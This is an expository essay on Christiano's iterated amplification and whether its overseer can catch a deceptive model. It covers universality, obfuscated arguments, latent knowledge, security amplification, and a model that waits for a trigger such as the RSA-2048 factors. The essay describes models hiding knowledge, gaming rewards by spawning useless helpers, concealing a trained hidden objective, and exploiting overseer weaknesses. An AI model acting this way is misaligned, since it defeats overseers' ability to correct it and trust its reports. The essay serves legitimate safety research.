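# Paul Christiano's iterated amplification and whether it can catch a deceptive model

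## How iterated amplification works and what the 2018 experiments tested

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system on tasks that no person can do or judge unaided. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed it in essays from 2016 onward and published the first experiments while working at OpenAI. The method gives a human judge a team of helpers, which are copies of the model being trained. A model's overseer is whoever judges its outputs or supplies the answers it learns from. Here the overseer is the human plus the copies, so it becomes more capable whenever the model does. This is attractive for safety because people could keep checking a system long after it became more capable than any one of them. It is much less clear whether such an overseer would notice a model that misleads it on purpose.

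A model needs a training signal, such as a program's score for a game of Go or a person's label for an image. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks where neither a program nor a person can reliably provide one, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A model that imitates human planners inherits their misjudgements, and one that learns from how the city actually fares must wait ten years for each new data point. The usual alternative is to train on a proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system that optimizes hard for that proxy may end up manipulating the people who give the ratings.

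### The training loop

Iterated amplification alternates between two steps, amplification and distillation. In amplification, a human, H, takes a question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, passes it to the current model, X, and reads the answer. After a few rounds, H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for H and the copies of X working together. In distillation, X is trained to predict in one fast pass what this slower team would have answered. H then works with the improved X in the next round of amplification.

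At the start X produces noise, so the team is no better than H alone. X first learns to answer the questions that H can answer without help. H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, X learns to answer those too, and so on. Training uses no outside score, so whether one transit design is better than another depends only on how H weighs costs against service when combining the subanswers. This is the main difference from AlphaZero, the game-playing system that the method most resembles. AlphaZero's network also learns to imitate a stronger, slower version of itself, but the rules of the game determine who won.

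Human time is expensive, so a second model, H′, learns to stand in for H. Four processes run side by side:

1. H answers sampled questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion and final answer that H produces.
2. H′ trains on these transcripts to predict H's decisions.
3. Amplifyᴴ′(X), with H′ in H's seat, answers a much larger stream of questions and stores each question with its answer.
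4. X trains by supervised learning on the stored pairs.

H′ has to keep learning to the end, because X's subanswers keep changing and H reacts to them.

One of the paper's own tasks is small enough to do by hand. Take a shuffle σ of the numbers 1 to 7 that sends 1 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, 5 to 4, and 4 back to 1. Where does 1 end up after eleven shuffles? H has two rules for halving the power:

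- even powers: σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))
- odd powers: σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Eleven is twice five plus one, so H asks X for σ⁵(1) and gets 5, then asks for σ⁵(5) and gets 2. H looks up σ(2) and returns the answer, 7. Stepping through all eleven shuffles also gives 7. The question and its answer go into X's training data. X learned fifth powers the same way at an earlier stage, from squares. Squares and cubes need only look-ups, which H can do alone. X learns these first, then powers 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and eventually up to 63.

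Suppose X gets one subquestion wrong and returns 4 for σ⁵(1). H follows the rule correctly, asks for σ⁵(4), receives the correct 7, looks up σ(7) and returns 5. The rule has no step to catch the mistake, so X trains on 5 as the answer. Some of the paper's other decompositions include checks. When the task is to find the distance between two points in a network, H tests whether the first step that X proposes is next to the starting point, and returns a question mark if it is not. But H does not check X's figure for the rest of the distance.

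### The ideal limit and the size of the overseer's lead

Suppose each distillation were perfect and H always asked five subquestions. X would first reproduce H alone, then H with five helpers who each reproduce H, then H with five helpers who each have five of their own. Ten rounds after the first, X would stand in for a tree of about 12 million humans, although each round needs only one coordinator and five calls to X. Christiano calls the endpoint HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is a person who can consult a perfect imitation of themselves, which can consult another, and so on without end. In 2016 he thought HCH was the best available way to define a person's enlightened judgement precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. He also guessed that a trainable version built on imitation would fall short of what the underlying predictor could do. Critics also doubt that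 a tree of trustworthy parts is trustworthy as a whole.

To teach X, the overseer needs to be only slightly more capable than X. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies together do 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from them, and they describe the team as "modestly smarter" than X throughout training. A small lead also gives X a target it can plausibly reach. Catching subversive behaviour seems to require a larger lead. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes amplification as two steps forward and distillation as one step back. On this account, the new model is stronger than the old one but "much weaker" than the team that trained it, so the team could recognise any subversive plan it makes. Christiano wrote in the same year that his methods against catastrophic failure would work far better if the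 overseer were significantly smarter than the model. These descriptions do not quite fit together. A 10% lead may be enough to improve a model's answers but far too small to catch a model that is hiding something.

### Five toy tasks

The 2018 experiments ran the loop on five puzzles: computing permutation powers, evaluating a chain of variable assignments, adding up a function over all inputs that match a wildcard pattern, finding distances in a directed graph, and finding which tree in a forest a given point belongs to. A hard-coded algorithm played H instead of a human, and the most basic questions, such as σ(2), always got a correct answer automatically. Puzzle sizes grew from 8 to 64, increasing whenever X matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data.

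X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on the true answers. Direct training needed tens of millions of true answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposition algorithm, depending on the task. Amplification used about twice the computation per question, because the team has to generate every answer that X trains on. It saved only the expert's labour, since X still trained on millions of questions that the machine team answered.

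So the loop can be stable, which was not obvious for a system that learns from its own half-trained copies. "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" also acknowledges several limits. A known algorithm can break down the puzzles it used, so the results "don't shed any light" on whether people can break down interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn messy human decompositions. The puzzles have true answers, which made it possible to measure progress, but the method is meant for domains that have none. X learned by imitation, though the researchers suspected that in many important uses the team would supply a reward for X to maximise. The training questions already covered every subquestion that H might ask, which a designer would have to arrange carefully in any realistic setting.

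None of the experiments included a model that was trying to deceive anyone. X began with random answers, and its mistakes came from lack of skill. The paper argues that coordinating copies of X should be easier than running a human team, because the copies are trained only to solve the problem in front of them and nobody has to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences" among them. That argument sets aside deceptive models, which would have conflicting preferences.

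The 2018 experiments tested imitation. According to the FAQ, though, imitation mainly serves to get each new model started, and most of the safety is supposed to come from rewarding the model for actions its overseer approves of, questioning it about its reasoning, and searching for situations in which it fails.

### Later tests with language models

With language models, the decomposition no longer has to be written by hand. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to solve tasks and to hand parts of them to new copies of itself. After practice on crafting puzzles of medium difficulty, it solved 88% of the hard ones, compared with 20% for a model trained to work alone. The method is related to Christiano's but doesn't test it, because the rewards came from programs that check answers or from another AI acting as judge. In a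 side experiment, the reward included a bonus for each helper that succeeded. The model gamed the bonus by launching many helpers on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate collapsed. This gaming was crude enough to detect by counting helpers, and rewarding the share of helpers that succeeded avoided it.

In the most recent test, from November 2026, *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) chained four long tasks together so that each correct answer unlocked the next. A model already trained on single tasks of this kind finished 55.2% of the chains when it worked straight through. After extra training to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of itself, it finished 77.5%. With only a hint to recurse instead of the extra training, it finished 47.2%. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a replication of earlier work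 on recursive language models, reported a similar problem, with models making redundant calls when they were allowed a second level of recursion. Recursive decomposition therefore makes language models more capable, at least once they have been trained for it. But in the chained tasks, a tool that knew the right answers confirmed every step, and an overseer has no such tool for a question beyond human scale.

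Only one of these newer studies tested whether splitting up a question helps people notice deception. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini break each question into subtasks, send people the ones it was unsure of, and assemble the results. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual searches, but did not change on three sets of deception-detection problems. The model had created subtasks about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

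The zero is weak evidence because the selection rule left only about ten items from each deception set, the raters were lay people, and the splitting went one level deep with no training loop around it. The explanation for the zero is more worrying because it does not depend on sample size. A decomposition can be sensible at every step and still leave out the one question that matters. A better prompt might fix that for gardening advice, but with harder material some of the pieces remain hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much a particular experiment reveals about whether an AI is scheming, and treats it as an open question to what extent such pieces are easier to judge than the whole.

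### Which failures the overseer has to catch

Even a perfect decomposition would guarantee little about how X reasons. The training targets come from the tree of subquestions, but X answers in one pass, and Christiano and colleagues expect that what it learns "will generally not mirror the structure used in training". In the shuffle above, X might notice that 1 returns to its place after seven steps, reduce eleven steps to four, and count off 3, 6, 2, 7. It would get the right answer by a method H never used. The researchers count this as a strength, since working through the pieces separately is often wasteful. But it also means that checking the decomposition doesn't show an overseer how X reaches its answers.

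Christiano distinguishes benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the model meets something it cannot handle and performs badly, perhaps erratically or in a way that an outside attacker can exploit. In a malign failure, it stays competent but works toward a goal that nobody intended. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out benign failures in the worst case, so he focused on malign ones. The distinction can blur when a system guesses human preferences slightly wrong and then searches every possible strategy for the one that best fits its guess. It has made an honest mistake, but it will still work against the people it serves. The output alone also can't show which kind of failure occurred. When X returned 4 for σ⁵(1), it may have been half-trained or it may have been trying to lead H to 5, and the transcript would be the same either way.

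Deception is the malign behaviour that is hardest for an overseer to detect, and it comes in two forms that call for different defences. In one, a model behaves well throughout training and lies only after a trigger, an input or event that has not yet occurred. Until then, the overseer has no lie to find. The permutation experiment shows how easily training could miss such a trigger. A run drew at most ten million puzzles, but 64 items can be shuffled in about 10⁸⁹ ways, so a model that lied about only one particular shuffle would almost certainly have finished training without lying.

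The model may instead be hiding something in its current answer. For example, it might recommend a transit design but leave out a flaw it has found. In this case, the overseer at least has the answer and can ask more questions of this copy of X and others. The overseer needs to know whatever X knows about the design, a standard Christiano later named universality.

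## Whether the overseer can know what the model is hiding

An overseer can be smarter than a model and still know less than the model about a particular answer. In 2016 Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. An agent, A, receives a task x and produces an output y. People care about the output's true value, U(x, y), but can't measure it directly, so a more capable overseer, B, rates the output, and A trains on the rating, B(x, y). If A learns something while producing y that B doesn't notice while judging y, the rating can differ from the true value, and training will push A toward outputs that B rates highly, even if their true value is low.

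Suppose the task is to write an original story, and A copies one from an obscure book. Even if B is a far better reader than A, B would have to search every book to find the copying, while A needed only one.

A toy problem shows how an intelligent overseer, B, can fail to catch a cheating model, A, because B lacks one fact about how A worked. Suppose an oracle, f, maps every 100-digit binary seed to a fixed 200-digit binary string that looks random. B asks A for a secret key of 200 random binary digits. An honest A tosses a coin 200 times. A cheating A picks a seed s, looks up f(s) and hands that over, so anyone who has s can rebuild the key. B could try out seeds, but a trillion lookups would cover only about one in 10¹⁸ of them. If B could see that A had looked up s, B could expose the cheating with one lookup.

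### Paying for explanations

An obvious remedy is to make A explain itself. Christiano considered a reward of B + λ·Info, where Info measures how much the explanation tells B about the output, and λ sets how much that counts. The trouble, as Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out, comes when a good explanation lowers B's opinion of the output. Some made-up numbers for the story task show what can happen:

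| What A does | B's rating | Info | Reward if λ = 0.5 | Reward if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies and keeps quiet | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Copies and names the source | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 11 |
| Writes an original story and explains it | 6 | 1 | 6.5 | 8 |

A does best by hiding the copying when λ is below 1.6, and by copying and then confessing when λ is above 1.6, because a scandal gives it more to explain. Writing an original story is never A's best option, whatever the value of λ.

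Wei Dai, a computer engineer who questioned Christiano's proposals at length in online discussions, asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to anything it didn't understand. Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that a system that refuses all of them will lose to one that doesn't. He also doubted that the rule was clear, since every action has some consequences that the overseer understands and others that it doesn't.

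### Universality

Christiano's 2019 answer was that the overseer should know everything the model knows. His essay *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define what that means. Because a model may lie about its beliefs, the essay allows any reasonable way of inferring them from its computation. For example, if a program prints 1 for some number, and would have printed 0 had the number been composite, one can say that it knows the number is prime. An interpretation is unreasonable if it supplies the hard reasoning itself, so a program that prints "yes" to every question doesn't count as knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

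The next step is to compare two sets of beliefs. Write 𝔼 for our own expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for the model's. The overseer dominates the model if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about what the two of them believe,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

An overseer dominates a model if, whatever we learn about their beliefs, our best guess at any quantity equals our best guess at the overseer's estimate of it. If the overseer expects a transit design to cost 3 billion dollars and the model expects 5 billion, we should say 3 billion, and learning more about the model's beliefs should not change our answer. An overseer is universal if it dominates every computation it might have to oversee, under every reasonable interpretation of that computation's beliefs. No fixed overseer could do this for every computation, so the overseer is allowed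 to grow with the computation, and Christiano hoped it would need only slightly more power than the computation it oversees.

Suppose that during training the overseer rewards each output with its own estimate of the output's true value, 𝔼¹[U(x, y)], and that the trained model always picks the output with the highest reward. If the model picks y over y′, the overseer must expect y to be at least as good. That is a fact about the overseer's beliefs, so it can serve as Φ. Let X be the difference U(x, y) − U(x, y′). The right side of the condition is then zero or more, so the left side is too, which means we also expect y to be at least as good as y′.

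The model knows about the concealed flaw in the transit design, so a universal overseer knows about it too and lowers the reward. When a reader asked how a trick would fail, Christiano gave the example of a model that proposes a computer with a hidden backdoor. If the backdoor would work, he said, the overseer knows about it. He acknowledged that a model could still win by luck if it acted on an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that happens to be right.

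### What the argument takes for granted

The condition is about whether we trust the overseer, so an overseer that persuades us with bad arguments can satisfy it. Christiano thought trust was enough to aim for, because people worry about AI when they expect something to go wrong, and an overseer that meets the condition removes that expectation. The condition is also more demanding than it looks, since our trust has to survive anything we might learn about either set of beliefs. Even so, our trust in the overseer is a poor substitute for the overseer being right when the model being judged has a reason to win misplaced trust.

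The condition also depends on who applies it. If a person thinks of a random number, no overseer can match that person's own estimate of it, so strictly speaking the overseer must know everything its judges know. Engineers at Google might find their overseer universal while their users, who hold different beliefs, do not. Christiano hoped for a better definition based on justified belief, but noted that philosophers had long worked on that without getting far enough. The argument also assumes that the model keeps choosing by reward after training ends, which a model that waits for a trigger would not do.

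The overseer also needs a way to find out what information the model has. Christiano sketched how this might work. Suppose a model has learned that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he lies, and deduces its answers from rules like that. An overseer with the same training data can work out that the rule would explain the data well, come to believe it, and repeat the deduction. Now suppose the model instead simulates, atom by atom, a room with Alice in it. The simulation contains the answer to whether Alice is upset, but only as positions of atoms, so the overseer has to search for the hypothesis that links atoms to moods. Christiano hoped this search would be little harder than the one that produced the simulation. He worried most about reasoning that works without any argument for it that people could follow.

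For real systems, he suggested training debaters or the amplified overseer alongside the model, or giving HCH interpretability tools, which are methods for reading what a network computes internally. He thought none of these was "plausibly universal without some additional mechanisms". He worked first on the idealised case, where the overseer can search perfectly for the best argument or advice, so much of the problem of catching a real model in a lie remains unsolved.

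Wei Dai doubted that closing the gap would be worth the effort. He argued that if the overseer must reverse-engineer everything the model does, training amounts to programming the model by hand in small steps, and ordinary machine learning would easily outcompete it. Christiano replied that the overseer needs to know only what the model knows, which is less than understanding everything it does. For example, a linear regression probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, yet running one is much easier than choosing the coefficients by hand.

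They also disagreed about track records. Christiano suggested that an overseer could trust a process it doesn't understand if the process had been right whenever anyone checked. Wei Dai objected that the hypotheses "it is right" and "it is right when I can check" might fit the record almost equally well. Christiano asked why the second should be so likely, and thought it probably harmless unless the process was actively working to make things go wrong. But he agreed that the hard case was a process that tells the truth to earn trust it plans to exploit later. Its outputs don't reveal the plan, so the overseer has to know what is going on inside the process, and Christiano didn't yet know how to provide that access.

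Access to the finished model may not be enough either. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger explained why in *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019). Suppose someone replaces a deceptive system with a lookup table that gives the same answers. The table does no thinking, so an overseer that inspects it will find no hidden beliefs, but its answers are just as deceptive. Real models aren't giant tables, but Hubinger thought that distillation could produce something similar if a powerful system chose what a simpler one should learn. Christiano replied that a table is easy to dominate, and that the overseer should aim to dominate the training process that produced it. This answers the objection to the definition but gives the overseer more to do in practice, because it now has to understand the model's whole history.

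### Arguments too large to check

Christiano's next difficulty came from experiments with debate, a method in which two debaters defend opposing answers in front of a judge. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested it in 2020 by having people debate physics problems before judges who knew less physics. They found ways to prevent several kinds of cheating, such as evasive answers and shifting definitions, but they couldn't solve what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could find.

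A dishonest debater can defend a false claim F by choosing a related claim A that has about an even chance of being true, then asserting both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false, but nobody knows which. Splitting each of them in the same way gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and still only one false one. An honest opponent may be sure that F is false but can say only that each claim has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. A judge who checks 100 claims at random will find the false one about one time in ten.

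An honest argument can be just as long as a dishonest one, and a single mistake can ruin it just as easily, so the judge has trouble telling the two apart. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such a dishonest argument for every physics question they had studied. They had hoped that debaters could support enormous arguments by examining only the disputed parts, but they came to think that a judge could essentially trust only conclusions the debaters could verify with their own computing power.

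Amplification has a version of the same problem. A decomposition may include subquestions that the model can't answer, and its wrong result then looks like the right result of a good one unless someone checks the whole tree of subquestions. The model may know that the conclusion is false, perhaps from patterns in its training data, without knowing where the mistake is. An overseer looking for lies would then find nothing by questioning copies of the model about each step.

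### Knowledge that training doesn't reach

In 2020 Christiano began using the term "inaccessible information" for things a model knows but its trainers cannot check. For example, trainers can check a model's predictions of what Alice will say against what she does say. The model probably also represents what she is thinking, to help its predictions, but nobody can check its answers about her thoughts. Trainers could reward answers that sound plausible and are consistent with each other, but the model could then learn to give whichever answers it predicts they will rate highest. It would score at least as well as an honest model. It might also be simpler, since it would only have to predict the trainers' reactions, while an honest model would need extra machinery to translate its representation of Alice's thoughts into words.

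Christiano concluded that amplification and debate probably couldn't solve alignment at scale on their own, because a model would eventually have knowledge that amplification would never produce. He still thought amplification was by far the best concrete strategy to scale up, and told a reader that he hadn't become more pessimistic and was trying to identify the hard cases. But his conclusion was a retreat from the hope that a large enough team of copies would have all of the model's knowledge.

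*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of a diamond kept in a vault. An AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system carries out the series whose predicted video looks best to people. In some of these videos, the diamond looks safe only because the actions tampered with the camera. The predictor must have represented the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted the video. So the designers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to judge.

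Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator reports what the predictor has worked out, while the human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. They agree on every case that people judge correctly and disagree when the tampering is too clever for people to see. If people mislabel even one example, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistake.

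Giving the judges AI helpers would improve the labels. This amplified overseer could spot tampering that fools an unaided person. Training on its answers would rule out a reporter that simulates an unaided person, but not one that simulates the amplified overseer. The latter would give wrong answers only where the predictor has learned something the amplified overseer can't work out, which is also where people most need an honest answer. Universality would mean there were no such cases, but nobody had shown how to achieve it.

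### A test of access

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at Anthropic that tested whether investigators could find a model's hidden objective with different levels of access to the model. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and not to admit it. The model also exploited other biases that it had only read about. Four teams that knew none of this then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its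 replies, did not.

The result fits Hubinger's point that an overseer needs the model's history. But the test used one model and had only one team in the restricted group, so skill or luck could also explain the difference. The training data contained the documents that had taught the model about the biases, so a good search could find something close to a description of the objective. If a model developed a hidden aim by itself, its training data might contain no such description.

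## Whether the overseer itself can be fooled

The overseer in iterated amplification consists of people and of models trained to imitate people, so whatever reliably fools a person will probably fool the overseer too. Christiano's examples included trickery, threats and bugs in the interface through which people give their judgements. A model that imitates people picks up these weaknesses. A model that searches hard for outputs people will approve of may find them by accident even if it isn't deceptive, and a deceptive model has a reason to look for them.

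Adding more copies helps against only some of these failures. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of his copies could overrule the one with the urge, and he calls building such groups reliability amplification. But if a clever argument can persuade him to sabotage the group, it would also persuade every copy that saw it. Security amplification is the task of making such an argument, or any other input that causes bad behaviour, much harder to find.

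### Making bad inputs harder to find

In 2016, Christiano proposed measuring a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly. By this measure, a system can be secure even if bad inputs exist, as long as finding one takes more work than anyone can do. He wanted each round of amplification to multiply the work required.

Suppose an attacker can make a billion attempts to find a bad input and initially needs 1,000. If each round adds 1,000 to the number needed, the system needs about a million rounds to exceed the attacker's limit. If each round doubles the number, twenty rounds are enough. If the attacker can later make a thousand times as many attempts, the doubling system needs about ten more rounds, while the other needs about a billion more.

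Christiano's intended method was meta-execution, in which many workers divide a task and each sees only a small part of the input and of the reasoning. The workers decide how to combine the parts and try not to create any message that would mislead the next worker. An attacker who controls the input therefore no longer controls exactly what each worker reads. Christiano tried the idea on three imagined weaknesses.

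One example was a magic phrase, such as "not playing solitaire", that makes a worker fail when it reads or even thinks of the words. Under meta-execution, no worker has to read the whole sentence. One copy of the worker sees a single word and answers questions about it, and other copies use the answers to work out that the sentence denies that someone is doing something. The phrase could still turn up in a message a worker writes, but workers can vary their wording at random, which makes it hard to force any particular unusual phrase on them. These defenses don't require anyone to know the phrase. If the phrase were as common as "one more", Christiano thought that probably nothing could be done.

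Splitting up the words doesn't protect against an unreasonably compelling argument, because someone eventually has to judge whether the argument is sound. Christiano hoped that a worker could ask whether a conclusion follows from two premises without reading any of them in full, and then review the record of such steps. If one step was misleading, a later round could split it further. But an argument might convince people at first, again when they reviewed an outline of how they had judged it, and again when they reviewed that review. An argument that survives every level is a fixed point that no number of rounds can remove, so attacking the system can never become harder than finding that argument.

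Christiano struggled to think of a plausible example of an unreasonable argument that would survive so much scrutiny, and he wasn't sure that people should call such an argument unreasonable. The obfuscated arguments that he and Barnes studied in 2020 come fairly close, because someone reviewing the steps is unlikely to find the false one.

Other judgements can't be split. A person may answer a question in twenty seconds without being able to say why, and some of these reactions may be badly wrong. Christiano's example is someone who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture. An attacker could construct a case that depends entirely on such a reaction. The workers can vary the details at random, look for reasons to distrust the reaction, and treat it as only one piece of evidence. If the reaction persists after these checks, Christiano again doubted that it counted as a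 weakness. His view is less reassuring if an attacker chose the question because of how people react to it.

### How simple a safe question has to be

*Universality and security amplification* turns the hope into a rough calculation. Imagine asking a person to pick a question at random, by any method that isn't actively evil, and let µ(Q) be the chance of getting question Q. The complexity of Q is then

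k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

A question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits, using base-2 logarithms. A group answers a complex question by splitting it into simpler ones until it reaches questions too simple to split. If those final questions are all simpler than the simplest attack on one person, an attack on the group must be more complex than an attack on one of its members. Groups made of groups would be even harder to attack.

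Splitting a question lowers complexity when the subquestion reveals little about the original question. For example, someone might ask when an event happened to find out whether it caused the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Half the time, the random method chooses a subquestion of some other random question, so a subquestion that many questions share comes up often and counts as simple. If every question splits into 16 parts, the chance of guessing the original from one part should be no better than 1 in 32, so each part has to omit about 5 bits of information about the original.

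Christiano thought that people could test part of this directly. At one question every 30 seconds, a full-time tester can try about 200,000 a year, and ten testers can try two million. He guessed that testers who concentrate on promising candidates would find attacks between ten and a thousand times as often as by random sampling, so a team could check whether 100 million random questions contain one. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack, and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same for numbers around 10³⁰. That means he trusted questions up to about 27 bits of complexity and distrusted those near 100 bits. He had no firm view about the range between, and he was sure that this definition of complexity was not the right one.

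### What security amplification leaves out

Christiano wrote in 2016 that security amplification removes only the weaknesses that came from the human. The learning process may introduce others, and a model may be unable to represent fully secure behavior. He also wrote that the method cannot replace informed oversight or protect an overseer from the agent it is training.

Without distillation after every round, the number of calls would grow exponentially. During distillation, the overseer must already be able to judge what the new model does. Security amplification assumes the overseer can do this, and a model that deceives its overseer during training undermines that assumption.

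Christiano thought the biggest uncertainty was whether meta-execution could work at all, and that even if it did, it would be hard to tell whether it had improved security. In a note added later, he still found the basic approach plausible but wrote that meta-execution "on its own can't work".

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues more broadly against relying on helper models to train or check a main system, because the main system can exploit their weaknesses. It rates the main system's ability to do this as high for the imitation version of iterated amplification and medium for debate, though these ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

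### Letting HCH check its own work

HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves, could also be corrupted from within. In an enormous tree, the ideas that spread best from person to person might serve some purpose other than answering the question. In 2019 Christiano proposed having HCH check its own computations through a filter. The filter takes the record of a computation, obtains the best argument that something in it is wrong, and then evaluates whether that argument is good enough to reject the result. It does this three times and uses the majority result. The checkers treat the record as possibly hostile, and they consult a version of HCH whose own answers have to pass the filter. If some pattern of reasoning works to subvert the tree, it presumably relies on knowledge of why the attempt could succeed, so a universal checker would have that knowledge too.

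If each check fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of the three fail is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

When each check fails 1% of the time, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time. But the checks have to be larger than the computation they examine, which gives them more chances to go wrong. Suppose a computation turns malicious one time in a million. If each check is ten times as large and fails ten times as often, the vote fails about three times in ten billion. If each check is a thousand times as large and fails a thousand times as often, the vote fails about three times in a million, which is more often than the computation itself turns malicious.

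These figures assume that the checks fail independently. If every check fails on the same 1% of records, the vote also fails on that 1%, and the extra checks don't help. An attacker who finds one of those records can use it successfully every time. Even if the checks do fail independently, a record that fools each one 60% of the time fools the vote about 65% of the time, because majority voting increases the failure rate when each check is more likely to fail than succeed. For such records, the hope seems to have been that only a small part of the tree would be hostile at once, and that a filtered tree too small to contain the same problem could detect it.

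Christiano's 2016 scheme for reliability amplification had three agents each propose an action and then vote on which proposals they approved of. If 99 good answers and one bad answer are equally likely, and agents with good answers can't recognise each other's as good, voting leaves the failure rate at 1%. A yes-or-no question suits a vote better because it has only one right answer. Christiano also warned that the scheme fails if the bad agent is much smarter than the others, since it could steer them toward mistakes too subtle for them to notice.

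### Whether trustworthy parts make a trustworthy whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2018 that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He adapted the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room as a whole can converse in Chinese, but the person inside can't use it to order the dish they want. Similarly, good people who each handle a fragment of a computation can't direct it toward what they want if none of them understands what it is for. Yudkowsky doubted that workers who know arithmetic and have one day to learn algebra could together use an advanced method for training neural networks, except by blindly running a program that understood it for them.

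Christiano replied that he had never argued that aligned parts guarantee an aligned whole. He thought systems become misaligned because something in them optimizes for the wrong thing, and he hoped to combine weak agents without introducing any such optimization. He agreed that if aligned agents together optimized for the wrong thing anyway, "we're back to square one", and he proposed settling the matter with experiments on simple tasks. ARC, the research centre Christiano later founded, also looks for ways to break a system into pieces that can't conspire. It says that clearing a model one neuron at a time, on the grounds that a single neuron can't be deceptive, is an extremely bad approach.

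Yudkowsky also described a program that solves Rubik's cubes while secretly using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Tests can show that it solves cubes, but it is much harder to show that it does nothing else. Christiano proposed using informed oversight to detect the side effect and separate techniques to look for situations in which a model would behave badly. If either proved impossible, he wrote, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

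Later that spring, Christiano awarded $10,000 for objections to his approach, in a contest he called *Prize for probable problems*. He gave half to Wei Dai for a post and discussion about corrigibility, which here means being honest and helpful to users and leaving them in control. Wei Dai began with the example of translation, which a bilingual person can do without being able to explain how, so workers who each see only one word will translate worse. Christiano accepted this loss of quality and described an "impoverished overseer" that can respond only to the billion most common questions. Wei Dai argued that people's sense of how to help someone may be just as hard to split up. With small pieces, the overseer would take requests too literally and misjudge what users want, while large pieces could contain attacks.

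Christiano replied that the overseer could start out bad at helping, as long as it didn't work against the user and became more competent with amplification. Wei Dai gave the example of an AI that is told to make money and hacks a bank, not knowing that its user would object. Christiano counted this as incompetence, but said the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would try to correct it. Wei Dai then said he had seriously misunderstood how Christiano used the word, and Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive.

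Their exchange also raised a problem that careful workers may miss. Suppose one worker asks what the user values, and another asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions seem harmless, but a system that acts on the second answer has no reason to let the user correct its view of those values. Christiano suggested asking what to do given a best guess about the user's values, though he said he didn't know exactly how an overseer should behave to stay corrigible.

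A further $3,000 went to the commenter eric_langlois, who argued that meta-execution can probably run any computer program described in its input. Each worker would carry out a small, harmless step, but the system as a whole would do whatever an attacker had designed. Attackers can similarly take control of real software by chaining together pieces of its own legitimate code. Christiano wrote in his award note that the comment showed why security amplification might be harder than it looks. He also said that a comment by Wei Dai had led him to lower his goals for security amplification, but he believed that the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

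Saunders added that limiting how much each worker sees, which is meant to protect the worker, may make the whole system worse at noticing an attack. Xu and colleagues saw a mild version of this in 2026, when their model's subtasks left out the question of whether an AI was behaving suspiciously.

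## Whether the overseer can catch a model that waits for a trigger

In 2019, Christiano gave the example of a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, and then turns against the people who use it. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, published as a public challenge, that is the product of two large primes. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but nobody knew them when Christiano wrote, and a random guess would have less than one chance in 10³⁰⁰ of being right. So the overseer can't show the model its trigger during training, even if it understands perfectly what the model is waiting for. If somebody later publishes the factors, the model may come across them in its ordinary input.

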